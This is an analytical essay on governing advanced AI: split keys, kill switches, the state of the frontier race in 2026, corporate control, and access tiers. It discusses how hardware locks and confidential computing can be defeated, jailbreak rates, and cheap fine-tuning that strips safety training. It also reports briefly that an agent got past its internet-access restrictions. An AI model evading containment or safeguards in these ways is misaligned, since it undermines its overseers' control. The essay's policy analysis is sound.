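The locks let the United States keep control of weapons it keeps in other countries. Most plans for AGI instead need a lock that protects weaker members from the country where most of the machines are, and that country's companies would probably design it.

| Case | Who builds | Who decides | Who can use it | Who has custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | COMSAT's contractors, with American rockets | The US alone on ordinary matters; the US and allies on 14 kinds of decision | Countries with access to an approved ground station | COMSAT |
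| Intelsat, 1973–2001 | Intelsat's contractors, alongside a growing number of rivals | At least four governors | Countries with access to an approved ground station | COMSAT until 1979, then Intelsat |
| Urenco | One jointly supervised company | Three governments, unanimously | Power companies that buy the fuel | The company, with a plant in each of the three countries |
| NATO nuclear sharing | The US | The US president, with allied approval | Allied air forces, if the US releases the bombs | American forces |

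### Data centres in several countries

MacAskill's plan for Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Bostrom would also spread a company's data centres across borders, as far as security allowed. He suggests that if the United States broke its promises, foreign governments could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their territory.

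Dividing the chips between countries would stop one government from taking all of them at once, but a government could still take enough to outmatch the project's rivals. If the project had ten times as much computing power as its nearest rival, the American half alone would have five times as much. A model running in both halves also has a full copy of its weights in each, so a government that seized half of the chips could get the whole model.

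Spreading data centres across many countries requires no new technology, since large companies already do it. The obstacles are political and practical. MacAskill notes that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States and that its supply would be easier to expand there. Each additional site also gives thieves another target.

### Splitting the key to the weights

MacAskill also wants the project to encrypt its weights and distribute parts of them among the founding members, so that nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of those members agreed. The simplest way to do this is to encrypt the weights as usual and split the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that lets any N of M people recover a secret while fewer than N learn nothing about it.

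Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project chooses a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives each country one point on the line. The first gets the point at *x* = 1, where *y* is 10, and the others get the points at *x* = 2 and 3, where *y* is 13 and 16. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and follow it back to *x* = 0, where *y* is 7. A country with only its own point can't do this, because lines of every slope pass through that point, so the key could be any number. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.) To require six of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

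Six of nine is also the threshold in MacAskill's founders' condition, so the key would physically enforce that legal requirement. But each country would count equally towards decryption, whereas votes under the treaty mostly follow ownership. Six of the eight smaller founders could decrypt the model without the United States and would have data centres to run it in, even though all eight together would have only 15% of the votes. American negotiators would probably insist on a second lock that only the United States could open, which would restore its veto.

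Splitting the key protects weights in storage. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it, and neither could a government that seized it before the founders approved its use. The protection is much weaker once the model is running, because the chips have to work with decrypted weights. Whoever runs the data centre might then copy them, and a later vote could not make that copy unusable. Splitting the key also would not stop a government with enough chips and staff from training a similar model.

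A partial remedy is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area and can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has offered a version since its H100 generation, designed mainly to protect customers from hackers and cloud company staff. In 2025 a group including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract the secret keys these proofs depend on. A host government that seized a data centre would have that access and far more money. Secret sharing is mature, but as of 2026 nobody has shown that it can keep a running frontier model from the state that controls the building. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

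### Shutdown keys

MacAskill's remaining safeguard is a kill switch on each data centre, which the leaders of all the founding members could use. Bostrom mentions a similar idea, in which some number of key-holders from a larger group could together disable important AI hardware remotely.

If a shutdown switch works only when somebody sends a signal, a government that seized a data centre could defeat it by cutting the outside connections first. In a safer design, the chips would run only while they kept receiving fresh approvals, so cutting the connections would shut the data centre down once the existing approvals ran out.

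The number of approvals required strongly affects how often the project would stop. Suppose the chips need new approval each month, and each of nine founders has an independent 5% chance of failing to give it, whether because of an election, a technical fault or an unrelated quarrel. If all nine had to approve, the project would continue in only 63% of months (0.95⁹). If six were enough, it would stop in fewer than one month in a thousand. Giving each leader a switch that can stop the project alone is equivalent to requiring all nine approvals. Any one government could then threaten to stop the project to win concessions, whereas under the six-of-nine rule it would take four.

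Approvals that lasted a month would still leave a government up to a month to use what it had seized. During an intelligence explosion, that might be long enough to copy the weights, remove the locks or train a successor. Daily approvals would shorten that time but make accidental shutdowns more likely. Neither monthly nor daily approvals would affect chips that had never had the lock, so a government with a separate stock of those chips could move a copied model onto them.

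Organisations have used N-of-M keys for years. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, needs at least three of seven trusted officers to attend before it can use the master key that secures the system. Applying such a rule to the chips in a frontier data centre is much harder, and the owner of the building might be the attacker. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit them. Controls built into chips are still at an early stage, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists them among the technologies that a future project should explore.

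Staff could provide a cruder lock. The same report proposes that technical workers, as well as leaders, should be able to start an emergency pause. If each data centre employed people from several member countries, a government that took it over would need their help or have to replace them. This would work best early on, since a sufficiently capable AI could eventually run the data centre without them.

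All of these devices give the other members time, which helps only if they can use it. For the founders of MacAskill's project, the most promising use would be to withhold new chips and chipmaking machines. A government that had seized locked hardware would need replacements, and for now it would have to get many of them from the countries it had just cheated. It would be in roughly COMSAT's position, with machines that depended on its partners. But the United States would depend on its partners much less if it built enough factories at home or stockpiled enough unlocked chips before it broke with them. The allies would therefore need the right to check how many advanced chips the United States had outside the project, as well as to inspect the project's own data centres. Negotiators would have to obtain that right before the project had produced anything worth seizing.

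## What a race does to capability and to decision authority

Rival developers can check one another only if they stay close in capability and answer to different people. Evidence from several years of racing is more encouraging about how many companies can build a leading model than about how many people control those companies.

### How close the leading developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score for each AI model. The score measures a model's performance, but it is also indirect evidence of its developer's capability, because a developer can stay near the top only by continuing to build frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June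 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for more than 98 days.

Epoch counts models rather than companies, which makes leads look shorter because a company often overtakes its own model. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI had the top-scoring model from September 2024 to June 2026 for all but about six weeks, when Google led. Globaia, which presents the same index on its website, counts 12 changes in the leading company since March 2023.

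OpenAI's lead was often very thin, though. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with margins of error that overlapped almost completely. Epoch treats any increase, however small, as a change at the top, and says some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's calculation, so a two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress. In Epoch's June scores, Google's and Meta's best models were six or seven points behind the leader. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, came out in May 2026 with about the same score as a Google model from the previous November.

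The race was still close in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place, with a score of 65, on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then entered in second place (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

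Three companies are close to the front, and a few more are perhaps half a year behind. But these comparisons mostly cover released models. A developer that kept a much better system for its own research could be further ahead than it appears on any public index, and that kind of lead would matter most in an intelligence explosion.

### Why so few companies can enter

Competition has kept several companies near the frontier but has not made it easy for others to join them. Nearly all of these companies depend on the same few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Three companies make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

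Developers that design their own chips still depend on these suppliers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by this memory and by advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor, rather than by the processors. Google has succeeded with its own chips, which it develops with Broadcom. Epoch estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of about two million Nvidia H100 chips. That gives developers an alternative to Nvidia, but both kinds of chip need memory and packaging.

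Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Five "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud data centres, owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power by April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on renting from such companies. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents it computing power and owns a stake in it. Counting developers therefore overstates their independence, since one supplier could slow down two or three of them at once.

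Growth in the computing power needed for frontier training could reduce the number of builders even without an intelligence explosion. Epoch finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If, for illustration, the computing power needed for a frontier training run grew fivefold each year, the new chips could support only half as many runs each year as they could the year before. Four equal developers would be down to one after two years if nothing else changed. Developers could avoid this by training more efficiently or using a larger share of the world's chips for training, but neither can continue forever.

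Governments also limit entry on purpose. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules several times since then. Some restricted chips still reach China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

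Export controls create a tradeoff for supporters of competition. They keep capability in fewer countries, which is usually their purpose, and may give American developers more time to pause. But if they work well, nearly all of the strongest remaining rivals will be under the US government's authority. Weaker controls would leave more independent builders but also a tighter international race.

### Who decides inside each company

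In World B, the imagined race between five equal companies, each company has one decision-maker. Some real developers are close to this. Shareholders normally elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, but founders can keep control through share classes like those in Bostrom's model. At Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders' shares have ten votes each and ordinary voting shares have one.

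Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the shareholder votes at Meta, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes there. Elon Musk controls a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in 2026. These votes determine who can be dismissed for making the wrong decision about when to train or release a model, though not the decision itself.

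OpenAI and Anthropic use more unusual structures that are meant to put their missions ahead of profit. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, held about 26% of the shares in OpenAI's business after a restructuring in October 2025, but it can appoint and remove all of the directors. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted that month, the foundation's safety committee can also block a model's release even when the company's own rules would allow it. That makes a small committee a blocking group for releases, at least on paper. But many of the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's, so the two boards are less independent of each other than the structure suggests.

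The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. The trustees are a check on ordinary commercial pressure, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

| Developer | Whose votes choose the leadership | Smallest group that can do it |
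|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1 person |
| xAI, owned by SpaceX | Elon Musk | 1 person |
| Google, owned by Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 2 people |
| OpenAI | The foundation's directors | A majority of its board |
| Anthropic | Directors, most of whom the trust can elect | A majority of its board |

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is a reason not to read too much into the last two rows. Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they no longer trusted him to be honest with them. They had a clear legal right to do so. But within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

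Four board members were legally enough to remove OpenAI's chief executive, but the staff and Microsoft could undo the decision. Many of the 700 employees who opposed it had shares they hoped to sell at a high price, so they were not neutral judges of the board's concerns. Their power could still be seen as a healthy check, because a chief executive who lost their confidence might be unable to act. The staff had this power partly because OpenAI could not work without them, which may stop being true of a company whose AI can do their jobs.

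A board that can restrain its chief executive today might not be able to do so after AGI. Forethought argues that a chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them. By default, a company's AI would follow either its chief executive or its governance structure. Forethought considers autocracy likely if the AI follows the chief executive and a major risk if it follows the governance structure.

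### What companies decided for themselves in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

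The change is understandable, since a developer that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that may be less careful. But the change makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, and a close race spreads capability.

OpenAI, by contrast, did slow down. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September OpenAI paused training again, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. On 28 September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than required on alignment tests, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. It resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October under strict containment, including no live internet access.

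OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported. This was fifty days after it withheld the previous version, about as long as a typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index. OpenAI still ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index, so stopping for several weeks did not force it out of the race.

It is less clear what a company would do if it needed to pause for a year instead of seven weeks. At the recent rate, a year of progress adds 14 points on Epoch's index, far more than the gap between the leading American companies. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents that had already embarrassed it, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a danger that only its own staff knew about.

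No outsider had a vote in either company's decision. OpenAI decided when to stop, which safeguards would be enough and when to restart. FutureSearch notes that OpenAI's leaders have publicly committed to hold off on further scaling, unilaterally, if they become less able to monitor the models. This commitment is useful, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it depends heavily on the people who made it. A company can reverse its own promise far more easily than nine governments can amend a treaty, though it can also respond to a new danger far more quickly.

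### What governments can require

The European Union has the strongest formal powers over these decisions outside the United States. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also block access in Europe by requiring a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But it cannot physically stop an American company from training a model in Texas, and losing European customers would be much less of a threat to a developer that kept its best system for its own research.

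American rules rely more on disclosure and promises. Illinois, for example, has passed a law on audits of AI developers. Auditors can reveal that a company is breaking its own safety rules, which might prompt its directors, customers or a court to act. But an audit alone doesn't let anyone outside the company veto a new model.

The White House accord of September 2026 has even less legal force, because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. The Associated Press described this as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord might still matter if the companies fear the president's anger, but their decisions would then depend on one official's mood rather than on a rule.

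Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better test of how far a company can resist its host government. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet PJ Media. When Anthropic still refused in February 2026, the government designated it a supply chain risk.

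Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under two laws, and the courts ruled differently. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against the government under a law that defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage a system. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one under a broader law. According to PJ Media, the broader law covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology, even without bad intentions.

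The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and within the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work. The ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the federal government. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

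Bostrom's double veto, in which a company and its government must both agree before a system is used, therefore held in this case. Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for uses it objected to, and the government could refuse to buy Claude at all. The government punished Anthropic by taking away business, but it did not take the weights or order the company to remove the restrictions, so Anthropic kept more independence than it may appear to have.

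Anthropic could not, however, prevent its rivals' models from being used for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could get a similar model from any developer that accepted its terms. This competition made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic for refusing. If Anthropic had been the only developer, a ban would have hurt the government much more, but the government would also have had a far stronger reason to take control of the company.

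### Whether the race could leave one winner

All of this evidence comes from a close race. A race spreads capability only while several developers can keep up, and the chance that one pulls far ahead depends on how much AI speeds up AI research.

A lead of about seven weeks gives a company little power over its rivals today. But if AI made progress ten times as fast, those weeks would amount to about 19 points on Epoch's index instead of two. That is more than the 16 points between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A company seven weeks behind would then be competing with a system more than a generation better than its own.

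The main disagreement is over whether research could keep accelerating. In a simple model, the number of chips stays fixed and AI systems do all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles how much research the company can do. If each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the software's efficiency *r* times, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before.

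If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it. If *r* is 1, the doublings come at a steady rate. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows. Nobody knows what *r* would be for fully automated AI research, and it could fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

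Even if *r* were high, the follower would go through the same acceleration seven weeks later. To win alone, the leader would have to use those weeks to do something its rival could not undo. It might buy up scarce chips, sabotage the rival's data centres, or persuade its government to shut the rival down. It could also stop selling its best model, to keep rivals from using it in their research or learning from its answers. Seven weeks might be enough for some of these steps if the AI were very powerful, but the leader would take a large risk by starting too early.

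The outcome may be more even, for several reasons. AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas, and a company cannot build a chip factory in seven weeks. Staff change employers, ideas leak, and rivals can often copy a method for much less than it cost to discover. Forethought accepts that bottlenecks might slow progress, competitors might soon catch up, and effects on the wider world might take a long time to appear.

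Recent evidence points in both directions. According to Epoch, OpenAI's researchers have been doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at public prices. But the leading score on Epoch's index had risen at a steady rate since September 2024, without the acceleration that an intelligence explosion would produce. The extra help may take time to show results, or a lack of chips may limit its effect. OpenAI also led the index for most of nearly two years without pulling away from Anthropic, which is evidence against a runaway lead at the present level of automation. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did nearly all of the research.

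A company that won the race alone might not stay under private control for long if the host government stepped in, as Forethought expects. One president would then make the decisions that several chief executives had made before.

### A worked example: the risk of a seizure of power

Invented numbers make these possibilities easier to compare. Suppose each decision-maker has a 10% chance of trying to seize power with frontier AI, and an attempt succeeds 5% of the time against equally strong rivals and 90% of the time without them. For now, assume the decision-makers act independently and a joint project has no outside rivals.

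With five rivals, each has a 0.5% chance of trying and succeeding (0.1 × 0.05). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. A lone winner has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9), and so does a joint project that one member controls.

If the joint project has nine equal members and six must agree, a seizure of power requires at least six members to want it, which has a probability of about 0.0064%. Multiplying this by the 90% chance of success puts the probability of a successful seizure at less than 0.006%. On these numbers, the joint project is more than 400 times safer than five rivals.

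However, this result depends on the votes binding the member with custody of the models and data centres. Let *b* be the probability that this member can ignore the votes and act alone. The project's risk is then roughly 9% × *b*, because the risk when the votes do bind is negligible. This is lower than the 2.5% risk from five rivals only if *b* is below about 28%.

That threshold assumes the five companies stay equal. If the race might leave a single winner, the race's risk is an average of 2.5% and 9%, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

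| Chance that the race leaves one winner | Risk of a successful seizure in the race | The joint project is safer if *b* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 28% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 42% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 64% |
| 100% | 9% | Almost 100% |

Someone who thinks a lone winner is as likely as not should therefore prefer the joint project, even if its votes would fail more than half the time. If they instead expect the race to stay close, they should want much better evidence that governments would obey a vote before preferring the joint project. People who agree about how dangerous power is can still disagree about which arrangement is safer, because they differ on how likely intelligence explosions and broken treaties are.

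The example also depends on the 5% success rate. If every attempt had a 19% chance against four rivals, five companies would be about as dangerous as a lone winner, because there would be five chances for somebody to try. Competition protects people only when rivals can stop one another. But a low chance of success might discourage people from trying, in which case the 10% figure is too high for the companies. The example also leaves out accidents and misaligned AI, which could change the ranking completely.

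Independence is the most doubtful assumption, as it was in MacAskill and Hadshar's model. A 3% chance that one political movement took control of six of the nine governments and wanted to rule the world would add about 2.7 percentage points to the risk. The project would then be more dangerous than five independent rivals, even if its votes always bound its members.

The companies may not be independent either, and if all five worked together, they would have no rivals to stop them. A 3% chance of such an alliance would roughly double the risk from competition, to just over 5%.

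The US government could also bring the leading American developers under one decision-maker. If it took over all five companies, the risk would rise to 9%, the same as with a lone winner. A 20% chance of a takeover would raise the total risk to 3.8%. But the United States would be the member most likely to have custody of a joint project's models and data centres. A government willing to take over five companies might also be willing to ignore a treaty, so anyone who fears a takeover has reason to be cautious about assuming that *b* is low.

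## Whether access to AI gives its users power

The invented example of a seizure of power included the people who decide how companies and governments use frontier AI, but not its other users. If courts, journalists, opposition parties and other governments had AI almost as good as a would-be autocrat's, they might notice an attempt to seize power sooner and resist it better. That would help whether the autocrat ran a company or a joint project, so wide access might make up for having few builders or few deciders. Whether it does depends on what users can do without the owner's permission and how far their systems lag behind the owner's.

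### What users can do against the owner's wishes

A company that sells API access can record its users' questions, refuse some of them, replace the model or close an account. It can also treat customers differently. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes stricter limits for accounts that the company considers higher risk, so two customers who pay the same price may get different answers.

One way users can get around these limits is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks for hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve got past Astra's training, although OpenAI also runs separate filters that may block the answer.

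Users can also train another model on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had done this with OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Distillation can give users a little capability of their own, but xAI already had the chips and engineers to build frontier models, which hardly any other customer has.

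Some owners let customers train a model further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the owner's servers. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could still have deleted the altered version or withdrawn the service.

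Nobody can do that to a downloaded copy. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of one of Meta's open-weight models with a single graphics processor and less than $200. Meta could not reverse the change.

| Level of access | Who must agree to a use | What a user can do against the owner's wishes | Can the owner end it? |
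|---|---|---|---|
| Questions through an API | Owner and user | Try jailbreaks, or train another model on the answers | Yes |
| Adapting a model on the owner's servers | Owner and user | Remove some safeguards until the owner notices | Yes |
| Running one's own copy | User | Anything the model can do | No |

The second column shows why publishing weights transfers authority as well as access. Every use of an API needs the owner's agreement, so the owner is a blocking group of one. A user with a copy of the weights and enough chips is a sufficient group of one, and the original owner cannot block that user from running the model. A company that sells API access can change the terms, so its customers gain neither authority nor lasting access.

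Downloading a model gives the user authority over one copy of that model, but no say over what the developer builds next. A user who runs the copy on rented servers also needs the cloud company's consent, and the user's own government may object. Cursor, an American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot could not take the weights back, but after an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, Cursor said it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees also proposed banning such models in federal systems and contracts.

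### How OpenAI nearly cut off Cursor

Cursor also offered its customers OpenAI's models through an API. SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the models on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, but said Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

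The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how people could use its models and their outputs, but did not describe them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

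A cutoff would have done limited damage. Competition between developers protected Cursor's users far better than any right they had. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI served only 5% of the tool's customers, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) points out that developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices.

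But OpenAI and SpaceX made every decision in the dispute, and the developers who relied on the models had to wait for announcements. SpaceX could negotiate because it is an enormous company with its own frontier models. A hospital or a small country that lost its API access would have much less to offer, and under a joint project with a monopoly it would have no other supplier of frontier models.

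### How developers graded access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Anthropic the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. About 50 organisations got access, according to Dataconomy (2026). Anthropic later began selling one underlying model both as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser ones for customers it trusts.

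OpenAI used more grades of access for Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cyber functions. A larger group of approved customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, could use Astra for common defensive work but not to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that other paying customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber tasks. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access to Astra, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new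 powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

These grades changed quickly. Astra was on sale through the API within about a week of the launch on 3 September. On 5 November OpenAI offered defenders a specialised model that finds exploitable flaws and checks that they are real. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents this model as part of Daybreak. Google also gave only a limited group access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of September.

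Grading access is a sensible response to a model that is useful to almost everyone but dangerous in a few people's hands. It also gives the owner a new kind of authority, because somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted defender, and in all these cases the developer made the list. Several companies' lists are less worrying than one, because a security researcher whom OpenAI turned down could apply to Anthropic. A joint project would have a single list, though its members could vote on the criteria.

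The restrictions also affect honest users. Frontier models had often refused requests from many cyber defenders before OpenAI offered them a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and might interrupt work unrelated to security.

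### A billion users without a vote

About 1.2 billion people use OpenAI's products each week, but none of them can vote on what OpenAI trains, when it releases a model or which requests the model refuses. The number of users therefore doesn't measure how widely power is distributed. Most of these users probably pay nothing, so they did not have access to the company's best system when Astra came out.

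Employees may need their employer's permission as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* notes that access for large organisations was off by default at launch, so an administrator had to turn it on.

Users can still leave for a rival. That gives them influence over price, speed and irritating refusals, but much less over whether a company starts a dangerous training run, because they may not know about the run until it is over. One user among 1.2 billion makes no difference alone, and organising several million is hard. It takes far fewer shareholders or directors to change a company's decision.

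Access to AI gives people power even if they have no influence over the developer. A small firm with a good model can compete with a larger one, and a local newspaper can search thousands of public records that it could never have afforded to read. These gains mostly change the balance of power between users, or between users and institutions that are not involved in building AI. Whether they also change the balance between users and the developer depends on how much better the developer's own systems are.

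### How far outsiders lag behind

Developers can use their models before anyone else. OpenAI's staff had Astra for weeks before its launch, and engineers used it to find a memory problem that was slowing down the company's coding tool in a test environment. Their fix cut the delay by a factor of 25. Such early access is an ordinary commercial advantage, but results from unreleased models have become more impressive.

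In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Mathematicians could check the proofs but could not put their own questions to the model, so OpenAI decided which problems it worked on. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed in November that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major security standards. Anthropic chose to publish this, but a less scrupulous developer that found a serious weakness in widely used encryption could have kept it secret and exploited it.

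One way to estimate the advantage of earlier access is to compare the length of task that each model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic wrote in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If so, a model *L* months old can complete tasks only 1/2^(*L*/4) as long as the newest model can. For example, if the newest model could do 16 hours' work, a four-month-old model could do eight hours' work and an eight-month-old model could do four.

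Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. If a developer also used its best model for two months before selling it, people who relied on open weights would be six months behind the developer's staff, a factor of about 2.8 with a doubling time of four months. The table shows the effect of the same delays if AI sped up research and shortened the doubling time to one month.

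| Lag | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 256 times |

Outsiders can probably tolerate the gaps in the middle column, because someone using a model from four months ago can still do a lot, partly by dividing long tasks into shorter ones. In the right-hand column, open weights would offer little protection against a hostile developer, even if open-weight developers stayed only four months behind. Those developers might well fall further behind, since they would not have the best AI to help with their research.

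The formula is only a rough guide to power because task length is a narrow measure, and doubling it does not mean doubling power. If a newer model can break into a system and an older one cannot, even a 1.2-fold difference in task length might decide the outcome. The measurements are also least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most here.

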